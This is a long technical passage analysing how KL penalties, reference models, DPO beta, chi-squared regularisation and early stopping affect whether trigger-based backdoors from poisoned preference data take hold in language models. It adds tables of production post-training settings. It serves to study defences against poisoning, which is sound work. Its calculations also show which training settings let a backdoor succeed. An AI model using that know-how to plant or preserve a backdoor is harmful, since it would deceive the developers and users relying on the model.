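For DPO, resets also restore the weight of pairs that the policy has already learned. In the earlier simplified calculation, with an optimiser that cancels the leading beta, raising the harmful answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.999 took 46 times as much training at a beta of 0.5 as at 0.1. Two resets, spaced evenly over the rise in the margin, reduce the training needed at 0.5 to about 1.6 times the amount at 0.1. The higher beta loses most of its protective effect because the poisoned pair never has to reach a large margin against any one reference model.

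Soft updates can weaken the restraint further. With a blending weight of 0.6 and steps of constant size, the reference model's parameters trail the policy's by less than one step. The log-ratio margins then stay close to zero, so every pair keeps nearly its full weight regardless of beta. This includes clean pairs, which continue to counteract the backdoor wherever the model treats triggered and ordinary prompts alike. The net effect could differ between attacks.

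Experiments without an attacker confirm that a moving reference permits more drift. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that their methods gave better responses than ordinary DPO at the same KL from the SFT model, and that their best results came at higher KL. They loosened the constraint deliberately, because moving away from the SFT model is useful when the new behaviour is better. The looser constraint would also make it easier for the model to learn a poisoned preference.

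In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the training data, while trust-region DPO made the chosen sequences more likely. If poisoned pairs behave the same way, a moving reference could make a learned preference more likely to appear in the model's output, where ordinary DPO sometimes fails to produce it.

Moving the reference during training isn't quite the same as lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering β on a schedule chosen to give the same ideal policy after each round. The schedule improved on a constant β, but resets did better still. The paper suggests this is because each reset keeps the policy near the good responses it found in the previous round. If the reward model is poisoned, those responses could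 include the backdoor. A clean reference would then become poisoned partway through training, and the penalty would start to hinder any later attempt to remove the behaviour.

### No reference

In reinforcement learning, removing the reference model means setting β to zero. The ideal policy then gives only the highest-scoring answers, although a real policy still has to find them. Reference-free preference losses keep some limits of their own. SimPO, for example, uses the loss

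−log σ( (β/length of chosen) · log policy(chosen) − (β/length of rejected) · log policy(rejected) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin. SimPO's β sets the scale of the comparison and doesn't measure any distance from a reference. For responses of 100 tokens, a SimPO β of 2 multiplies the difference in their total log-probabilities by 0.02. It therefore can't be compared directly with a DPO beta of 0.1.

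Without a reference model, as in SimPO, the loss depends only on how likely the current policy is to give each response. DPO can give a poisoned pair little weight once the harmful answer has become much more likely than it was, even if the model still almost never gives it. SimPO continues to give the pair substantial weight until the harmful answer has a higher length-adjusted probability than the other response. This could help an attacker whose target model starts with a strong tendency to refuse. It could also help a developer with clean data remove an existing backdoor, because training would not keep the policy close to a poisoned reference model. Neither prediction has been tested under poisoning.

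Developers have other reasons to drop the reference model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that using one doubles the memory and computation needed to evaluate responses. The survey also cites an opposing argument that, without the reference constraint, a policy can degenerate by giving some responses extreme probabilities. These arguments are about computing resources and ordinary response quality, and they give no basis for predicting how well a backdoor will transfer.

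The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B with five preference losses on data poisoned by a different attack. They added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the preference labels to make the model less helpful or less harmless when the trigger was present. They measured attack success as the drop in a separate reward model's score compared with a cleanly trained model, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness.

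| Loss | Uses a reference model? | Average attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Yes | 30.0 |
| rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels | Yes | 28.6 |
| SLiC-HF | No | 28.4 |
| SimPO | No | 27.6 |
| IPO | Yes | 22.7 |

Removing the reference model did not by itself make the attack stronger. Both reference-free losses gave slightly lower scores than DPO, and the lowest score came from a loss with a reference. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO did better partly because it overfits less, which is consistent with its finite target for each pair. But poisoning also affected responses to ordinary prompts most under IPO. Without the trigger, the IPO model's helpfulness score differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

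The losses differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled test. SimPO adjusts for length and adds a target margin. SLiC-HF stops comparing two responses once the gap between them is large enough, and it also trains directly on the chosen response, which in a poisoned pair is the attacker's. A gap of 2.4 points between DPO and SimPO could easily come from these differences or from how well the settings suited each loss. All five runs started from a clean SFT model, so they don't test whether removing the reference would help clean up a model that was poisoned earlier.

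## Can a tighter KL penalty serve as a defence, and what does it cost?

A tighter KL penalty can keep a backdoor out of a PPO-trained policy if the poisoned reward margin is moderate, but it also limits the changes the developer wants. Stopping training early might protect as well or better, at least when the policy learns the backdoor slowly. No published experiment appears to have compared the two defences against a backdoor attack, so this comparison is based on studies of unintentional reward errors and on calculation.

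### Honest reward errors

Most of the evidence on KL penalties and faulty rewards comes from experiments without an attacker. These experiments study overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under an imperfect reward model keeps rising while its actual quality stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose, then fell.

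Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient in PPO. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits the size of each update, so even the runs with a coefficient of zero were somewhat constrained.

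A poisoned proxy reward model also rewards harmful answers. A KL penalty that achieves a higher proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL could therefore leave more of the backdoor in the policy. This is an inference from experiments without poisoned data.

DPO overoptimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. As KL grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own rose and then fell. Runs with a low beta (a weak KL penalty) peaked after about a quarter of an epoch. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation and usually ended at a lower KL for the same beta.

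Later work mostly confirms the pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) suggests that a reference model can do more than slow training. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a reference-free objective led to rapid overoptimisation at learning rates above 0.0000001, while KL-constrained training stayed stable at 0.000001. Tightening PPO's limit on each update did not stabilise the reference-free runs. The two objectives differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

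Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a preference dataset can justify. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Once K passes about log M, further drift brings no more true reward. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained at least 97% of the variation.

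For the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, log M is 10.7 nats. The full theory gives a lower figure if many of the labelled responses are irrelevant to a given prompt. In the earlier worked example, a complete backdoor needs 6.9 nats on a triggered prompt. A budget large enough to make full use of the honest labels could therefore also allow the backdoor, even if the developer enforced that budget separately on every prompt.

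A smaller KL budget also leaves the reward unchanged. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about unintentional reward errors and recommends correcting the reward instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely alter the reward, and this worked better than a KL penalty across its experiments. The paper doesn't show that the method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that favours every kind of harmful answer after a trigger might create such a region.

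### Early stopping against a backdoor

A simple model of PPO shows how early stopping and a KL penalty could affect a backdoor differently. Suppose that the policy chooses between two answers and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective. If p is the current probability of the rewarded answer, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to

p · (1 − p) · [margin − β · (rise in log-odds so far)].

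The factor p appears because the policy learns only from answers it generates. The penalty term inside the bracket eventually stops the rise.

The backdoor from the worked example has a reward margin of 2 and starts at 0.1%. A refusal that the developer wants might have the same margin, but the SFT model already gives it 10% of the time. Training to convergence with a KL coefficient of 0.5 raises the refusal to 86% and the backdoor to 5%. If the developer instead uses no penalty and stops when the refusal reaches 86%, the backdoor stays at about 0.1%. The backdoor would need about 44 times as much training to reach 50%.

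Early stopping does better in this example because the speed at which a behaviour is learned depends on its starting probability, while the KL penalty depends only on the logarithm of that probability. A rare behaviour is therefore learned much more slowly than a common one, but its KL penalty is only somewhat larger.

Real networks probably have a much smaller safety margin than this, because what they learn on one triggered prompt can generalize to others. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments at 3% poisoning, a second epoch was enough for the backdoor to appear. Early stopping also only delays the backdoor, whereas a strong enough penalty in PPO limits how strong it can become, however long training continues.

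This contrast is weaker in DPO, because a higher beta mainly delays a backdoor whose labels all agree, as stopping early does. Pathmanathan and colleagues varied beta under attack but didn't test whether shorter training at a low beta would protect the model as well as a higher beta.

### Heavy-tailed errors

For some reward errors, no KL penalty is enough. The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error, and depends on how quickly extreme values become rare among the reference model's responses. A reward is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential in t, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential.

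Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise produce responses with rewards above 1,000. This would add at least 10 to the average reward at a KL of only about 0.15 nats. Producing responses with rewards above 100,000 once in every 10,000 responses would also add at least 10, at a KL of about 0.0024 nats. A policy can gain any amount of reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero by producing responses with more extreme rewards less often. If those rewards come from errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference model. With an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−t), both example policies would have a KL of about 10 nats.

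The paper also proves that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero. In that case, optimising the faulty reward still produces real improvement.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards are evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, but not proof, and a stronger search might find more extreme sequences.

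A trigger doesn't by itself create a heavy tail. The poisoned reward model scores harmful answers higher by a finite margin, and the full KL penalty still applies on each triggered prompt. The average KL can stay small because triggered prompts are rare, which is a different mechanism from the one in the theorem.

Poisoning breaks the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of true utility. If the true utility of refusing is 2 units higher but the poisoned reward favours compliance by 2, the reward model has an error of 4 units in favour of the worse answer. The attacker has placed the largest errors where utility is lowest, so loosening the penalty makes the policy worse even though every reward is bounded. The researchers doubt that errors that arise without poisoning are independent of utility either. They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw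 overoptimisation, even though the reward models the researchers tested looked light-tailed.

Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure and would also limit a backdoor. If no two rewards can differ by more than 1 and the KL coefficient is 0.2, the log-odds of a harmful answer can rise by at most 5. Ideal training would then raise its probability from 0.1% to no more than 13%. The same bound would limit how strongly the reward model could favour a good answer.

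### What a tight penalty costs

The KL penalty depends only on how the policy's probabilities change, so it penalises wanted and planted changes of the same size equally. A tighter penalty therefore also limits wanted changes, such as learning to refuse. With a reward margin of 2 and a coefficient of 0.5, a refusal with a starting probability of 10% reaches 86%, but one that starts at 1% reaches only 36%. Raising the coefficient to 1 lowers these results to 45% and 7%.

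The poisoned margin may also be the larger one, because labels on triggered pairs can be unanimous. If it is 4 instead of 2, the backdoor reaches 75% at a KL coefficient of 0.5. Bringing it back to 5% requires a coefficient of 1, which leaves the first refusal at 45%.

DPO experiments on clean data directly show the loss in performance from a tighter KL penalty. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two SFT models on about 64,000 preference pairs at several values of beta. The table gives the models' length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

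| DPO beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO (SFT model) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Mistral scored best on AlpacaEval at a beta of 0.01, and Tulu at 0.02. At 0.1, Mistral's improvement over the SFT model was about three-quarters of its best, and Tulu's was less than half. A developer choosing beta by these scores would pick a value well below 0.1, and the earlier calculations suggest that such a low value barely slows a backdoor. Those calculations predict substantial protection at 0.5 and 1, but the sweep didn't include these values, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would be lost. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, so the sweep also doesn't show how beta affects whether a model refuses harmful requests.

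Low betas also made the models more likely to apply the preferences they had learned. Before training, the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of validation pairs. This rose to 49.5% after training at a beta of 0.1, and to 70.4% at 0.005. A backdoor similarly has to make a harmful answer more likely than a refusal that was initially more likely, so low betas that help honest preferences change the output should also help poisoned ones.

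A developer who suspects the SFT model might use a trusted reference model from elsewhere, but an unrelated one might reduce ordinary performance. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference could improve DPO, but only when it was similar to the model being trained, for example in its architecture or pretraining data. They didn't test poisoned models.

### Chi-squared regularisation

A different penalty could restrain rare answers more strongly while leaving common ones room to grow. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak because its cost rises only with the logarithm of the probability ratio

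z = policy(y) / reference(y).

They add a second penalty, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of (z − 1)²/2 over the reference model's responses. This penalty rises in proportion to z, whereas the KL penalty rises with log z. If a response becomes 1,000 times more likely, z is 1,000 but log z is only 6.9.

Their method, χPO, changes one part of DPO. Where DPO uses log z for each response, χPO uses z + log z, so the loss on a pair becomes

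−log σ( β · [z(chosen) + log z(chosen)] − β · [z(rejected) + log z(rejected)] ).

The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the derivation of the DPO-style loss. The full method also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range, so a pair stops affecting training once the policy favours the chosen response strongly enough.

If rewards lie within a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times more likely than it was under the reference model. With the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For a range of 2 and a β of 0.1, these factors are about 485 million and 21. The limit applies to each response, so it also applies to the total probability of all harmful responses.

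The next table shows the calculated optima under both penalties for the backdoor that starts at 0.1% and the refusal that starts at 10%, each with a reward margin of 2. They are not experimental results.

| β | Backdoor, KL only | Refusal, KL only | Backdoor, KL and χ² | Refusal, KL and χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 45% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 86% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.9% | 72% |
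| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.8% | over 99.9% |

At a β of 0.1, the combined penalty lets the refusal become almost certain but keeps the backdoor below 2%. No single KL coefficient separates the two behaviours as well. On triggered prompts, the attacker would need a reward margin of about 51 to make the harmful answer as likely as the refusal, compared with 0.69 under KL alone.

This advantage holds only if the wanted behaviour is already fairly common. A refusal that starts at 1% would reach only 18% at the same β. The combined penalty also offers little protection if the reference model is poisoned. When the reference gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, a fivefold increase makes it certain.

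On clean data, χPO's performance held up much better than DPO's under a loose KL penalty. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. At a beta of 0.05, DPO's win rate fell from 55.8% after one epoch to 38.0% after four, while χPO's fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. At 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%.

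The theory concerns rewards that are wrong because the data contain too few examples of some responses. Adding unpoisoned data reduces this error. Poisoned rewards can be wrong even where examples are plentiful, so the guarantee of good performance doesn't apply to them. The limit on the probability ratio still applies as long as the poisoned rewards stay within the assumed range.

Updating the reference would weaken that limit. In a blog post, Xu, Lu and colleagues argue that the policy mirror descent algorithm used for the Kimi models implicitly adds a χ² penalty, measured from a reference that changes periodically. If a developer trained to the optimum at a β of 0.1 and made the resulting model the new reference after each round, the probability of the backdoor behaviour in the table would rise from 1.8% after the first round to about 32% after the second, and the behaviour would be almost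 certain after the third.

No published experiment appears to have tested χ² regularisation against a trigger. The closest work is *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with a bounded squared loss to limit the damage from a single wrong label. The paper tests this on GPT2-large with 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, flipping labels at random to simulate corruption and privacy protection. When the corruption came first, SquareχPO's win rate against the SFT model was 67.0%, compared with 64.2% for χPO. When the privacy step came first, the rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. *TPO* (2026) tests other variants of DPO with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, either at random or according to their margins, but it adds no trigger.

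Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much true reward their method can lose. One term in the limit shrinks as the dataset grows, but another is proportional to √α, where α is the chance that any given label comes from an arbitrary source, so more data doesn't remove the effect of a fixed share of corrupted labels. The theorem assumes the same α for every label, whereas a backdoor attacker corrupts nearly all the labels on triggered prompts and few elsewhere. The limit is also loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying √α is at least 7.4, even before including constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. At an α of 5%, the limit is therefore at least 1.65, although a policy can lose at most 1.

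## What KL settings and reference models do production post-training runs use?

Most published recipes keep the policy only weakly tied to the reference model. PPO runs with a learned reward model have used KL coefficients between 0.001 and 0.02. DPO runs have used betas of 0.1 to 0.5, or 5 in a version of the loss that averages over tokens, where a given beta constrains the policy less than it would in the standard loss. Several recent reinforcement-learning recipes have no KL penalty, but most of their rewards come from automatic checks. A poisoned preference pair can't change the result of such a check, so training on automatic checks and training on preference data need separate tables.

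### Training on preferences

The first table covers training on human or model preferences. Its figures come from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*; Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022); Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024); and *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its training data and code. The newest entry comes from the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), by a Japanese open-model project.

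| Model | Algorithm | β | Reference model | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO | 0.02 | SFT model | 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | PPO | 0.001 | Starting policy | About 506,000 prompts |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B, 2023 | PPO | 0.01 | "Original policy" | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, 200 to 400 batches of 512 |
| Llama 2-Chat 34B and 70B, 2023 | PPO | 0.005 | "Original policy" | As above |
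| Llama 3, 2024 | DPO, summed or averaged not disclosed | 0.1 | Not disclosed | Learning rate 10⁻⁵, six rounds |
| Tulu 3 8B, 2024 | DPO, averaged over tokens | 5 | SFT model | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, one epoch |
| Tulu 3 70B, 2024 | DPO, averaged over tokens | 5 | SFT model | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷, one epoch |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 2025 | DPO, averaged over tokens | 5 | Starting policy | Learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁸, one epoch |
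| Olmo 3 Think 32B, 2025 | DPO, averaged over tokens | 5 | Starting policy | Learning rate 7 × 10⁻⁸, one epoch |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, 2025 | DPO, averaged over tokens | 5 | Starting policy | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, one epoch |
| LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B, 2026 | DPO | 0.5 | SFT model | Peak learning rate 9 × 10⁻⁷, two epochs |

This sample of recipes does not cover the whole industry. It leaves out the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, Nemotron and Magistral models, among others.

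### The PPO coefficients

Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001 is the smallest in the table. KL typically stayed below 100 nats during training, and at 100 nats the penalty is 0.1 reward units. Because the reward was the preference model's raw score, the Bradley–Terry formula translates a 0.1 difference between two responses into a predicted 52.5% chance that annotators pick the higher-scoring one. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". In the earlier worked example, the penalty for a complete switch to compliance would be 0.007 reward units at this coefficient.

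OpenAI's coefficient for InstructGPT was 20 times larger. OpenAI found that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best and that 0 and 2 gave poor results. Like Rando and Tramèr, OpenAI kept training the policy on ordinary text during PPO. It used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated and multiplied the pretraining gradients by 27.8.

Meta whitened the rewards for Llama 2-Chat, which means rescaling them to a standard spread, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. If the rescaled rewards had a standard deviation of one, the KL penalty for a complete switch in the worked example would be between 0.03 and 0.07 standard deviations. A poisoned reward model could outweigh that penalty by scoring the harmful answer only slightly higher. Meta also stopped training early, using held-out prompts to decide when. Each run lasted 200 to 400 batches of 512 responses,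 or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total.

The best coefficient also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters. Performance dropped less with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a smaller β then gave better results than the 13-billion-parameter model achieved. A developer with a strong reward model therefore has good reason to loosen the KL penalty. This could be a mistake if the preference data is poisoned, because a backdoored reward model can look strong on ordinary prompts, as Rando and Tramèr's did.

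### Reading a DPO beta

Ai2 divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so its beta of 5 can't be compared directly with Llama 3's 0.1. If both responses in a pair are L tokens long, a beta of 5 has the same effect as an ordinary beta of 5/L, which is 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.005 for responses of 1,000. The average response in Llama 3's preference data is 284 tokens, and at that length the equivalent beta would be about 0.018.

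Ai2's setting is therefore looser than an ordinary beta of 0.1 for most chat answers, and looser still for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. If LLM-jp-4 used the standard loss, which sums over tokens, its beta of 0.5 is the tightest setting in the table. The earlier calculation suggests that a beta this high could slow a unanimous backdoor considerably, while values of 0.1 and below would barely slow it.

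Learning rates differ even more than betas. Llama 3's is more than 100 times that of Olmo 3 Think 32B. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows why a beta means little without the learning rate. It compares a run at a beta of 0.1 with one at half the beta and twice the learning rate. Their validation losses agreed to the third decimal place, but by the sixth epoch the run with the lower beta had about ten times the KL from the reference model.

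Ai2's tests for Tulu 3 show how training length interacts with beta. Its researchers used token-averaged DPO, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, to train an early SFT model that had averaged 55.7 across their benchmarks.

| β | Epochs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Over three epochs, a higher beta limited the damage but never produced a gain over the SFT model, while cutting training to one epoch did produce one. Ai2 kept the beta of 5 and the single epoch for its final models and used a larger batch size.

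For Olmo 3, Ai2 kept beta fixed and searched over the learning rate and dataset size, because performance rose to a peak and then fell with further training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a search over beta, learning rate and batch size for ordinary, token-averaged and online DPO (which collects new responses from the policy as it trains). Its tables compare the resulting models with the SFT model on average benchmark score. A developer who chooses beta by benchmark scores has no particular reason to arrive at a value that protects against poisoning.

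Tulu 3 also shows how much a model's safety behaviour can change at these settings without an attacker. Ai2 measured it with six benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model refuses unsafe requests. The 8B model's average fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO with a beta of 5. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its rules, the score fell from 88.3 to 69.7. These scores fell even though the SFT model was the reference, so the loss was meant to keep the policy near a model that refused more often. Part of the change may have been useful, because the score rose from 90.4 to 92.4 on XSTest, which also checks that a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

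Llama 3's DPO loss has an extra term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model directly on the chosen response. Meta added it to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling, which can happen with ordinary DPO. In a poisoned pair, this term would make the attacker's response more likely. That could make a model that has learned the poisoned preference more likely to act on it, although no one appears to have tested this.

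### Where the preferences and the reference come from

In the Llama recipes, preference data affect the model before the stage that has a KL penalty. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on all the human comparisons it had. It then sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt its annotators wrote, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and added it to the SFT data. DPO started from the resulting SFT model, which is also the usual reference model for DPO. Meta repeated the process six times, with new preference labels and SFT data each time.

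A poisoned label could therefore reach the reference model through the reward model. This is an inference from the order of the stages, since Meta wasn't studying attacks. The attacker would have to mark the preference as strong, because Meta discarded pairs whose responses annotators rated as close. But the procedure reuses annotators' prompts, so a trigger written into a prompt could reappear in the SFT data. Llama 2-Chat had a similar sequence. Its first four versions used only responses selected by a reward model, and PPO then started from a model trained this way.

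Anthropic also reused annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, which Rando and Tramèr's attack requires. It combined 137,000 of them with 369,000 prompts written by a language model. If the generated prompts contained no triggers, adding them would have cut the share of triggered prompts by almost three-quarters.

Newer open recipes rely much less on human annotators. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, and Ai2 built the preference pairs from those ratings. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used no ratings. It took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the larger model would reason better. Neither recipe has human labels for a malicious annotator to reverse. An attacker would have to tamper with the public prompt collections, the models that write the responses,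 or, for Tulu 3, the model that rates them.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answers. Many recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Lambert explains that GRPO implementations with a KL penalty usually add it to the training loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward.

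The next table adds two smaller projects. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that works with images and text, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics problems.

| Model | Algorithm | KL coefficient | Other details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B, 2024 | PPO | 0.05 | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tulu 3 70B, 2024 | PPO | 0.07 or 0.7 | Learning rate 10⁻⁷, realised KL "well below 1" |
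| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 2025 | Modified GRPO | None | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, 1,400 steps, KL rose gradually |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, 2025 | Modified GRPO | None | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, 750 steps |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, 2025 | Modified GRPO | None | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, 450 steps |
| Leum-VL, 2026 | GRPO | None | Learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, 150 steps, realised KL below 0.3 |
| Aryabhata 2, 2026 | Modified GRPO | None | No reference model in memory |

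The Tulu 3 paper gives the KL coefficient for the 70B model as 0.07 in a table and 0.7 in the text. The difference may not have mattered much. A correct answer received a reward of 10, so even at 0.7 the optimal policy would raise the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 14, which is enough to make almost any existing skill reliable.

The low realised KL in that run must have had another cause, and Ai2 suggests it was the low learning rate. In early trials with a higher rate, KL could rise sharply and benchmark scores fell. A model that is often right already can also improve with very little KL. Before this stage, the 70B model solved 62% of the problems on the MATH benchmark. A policy that gave only its correct answers to such problems would have a KL of ln(1/0.62), or about 0.5 nats, from the reference. A low KL in maths training is therefore weak evidence that the same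 settings would block a behaviour that the reference model almost never shows.

Ai2 has reduced the KL penalty over successive recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained Ai2's OLMo 2 1B model through each post-training stage, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and the same 10-unit reward. Ai2 dropped the penalty for Olmo 3.

### Why developers drop the penalty

Ai2 calls removing the KL term common practice, citing the GLM-4.5 report and two papers on improving GRPO. It says that this lets the policy change more freely, and that training stayed stable and didn't over-optimise the reward. Aryabhata 2's developers left out the KL term because the policy and a reference model together didn't fit in the memory of their two H100 processors.

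Removing the penalty can destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the model received a reward only at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. A KL coefficient of 0.04 kept training stable. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured their distance from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Such a penalty can stabilize each update without keeping the final model close to a trusted checkpoint.

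Automatic checks make a KL penalty less necessary because they leave fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also omits the penalty on general chat prompts, where another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores the responses. These prompts make up 20% of the data for Olmo 3 Think and 29% for Instruct.

The Qwen judge never trains on Ai2's preference pairs, so a poisoned pair couldn't corrupt its scores. If the judge itself had a hidden bias, no KL penalty would limit how far that bias could move the policy. If the earlier DPO stage had left a backdoor, this training would have no reference model to preserve it or to pull the policy back towards a cleaner checkpoint.

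### What restrains the policy instead

Ratio clipping is the most common substitute for a KL penalty. For each token, the algorithm compares the current policy's probability with the probability under the policy that generated the batch. In Olmo 3, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.272 times the old one, and a penalised token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old one. Earlier PPO recipes mostly used limits of 1.2 and 0.8. Ai2 raised the upper limit to allow larger increases in probability.

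Clipping limits how quickly the policy changes far more than how much it changes in total, because each batch sets a new starting point and increases can compound. A token with a probability of 0.001 could approach certainty after about 29 batches if its probability rose by 27.2% per batch. The Olmo 3 runs in the table lasted from 450 to 1,400 steps. When the developer takes only one gradient step per batch, as in Leum-VL, the policy is unlikely to reach the clipping limits.

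Leum-VL's small realised KL more likely reflects a low learning rate and a run of only 150 steps. The figure's meaning depends on whether the developers averaged it per response or per token. A KL of 0.3 per response is a slight change, but 0.3 per token would total 60 nats over a 200-token response.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from a group in which every response earns the same reward, and Ai2 removes such groups from training. With eight responses per prompt, a behaviour that the policy shows in one in a thousand responses would appear in only about 0.8% of groups. Training is therefore slow to reinforce rare behaviours, whether or not the recipe has a KL penalty.

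### Commercial fine-tuning services

Several companies let customers run DPO on their own preference data. OpenAI allows any beta from 0 to 2, and its documentation says that higher values keep the model closer to its previous behaviour. The default is "auto", which uses a value that OpenAI chooses but doesn't document. Microsoft describes 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for GPT-4o on Azure. AWS permits only 0.001 to 0.1, for a setting it calls "adam_beta" but describes as the DPO inverse temperature.

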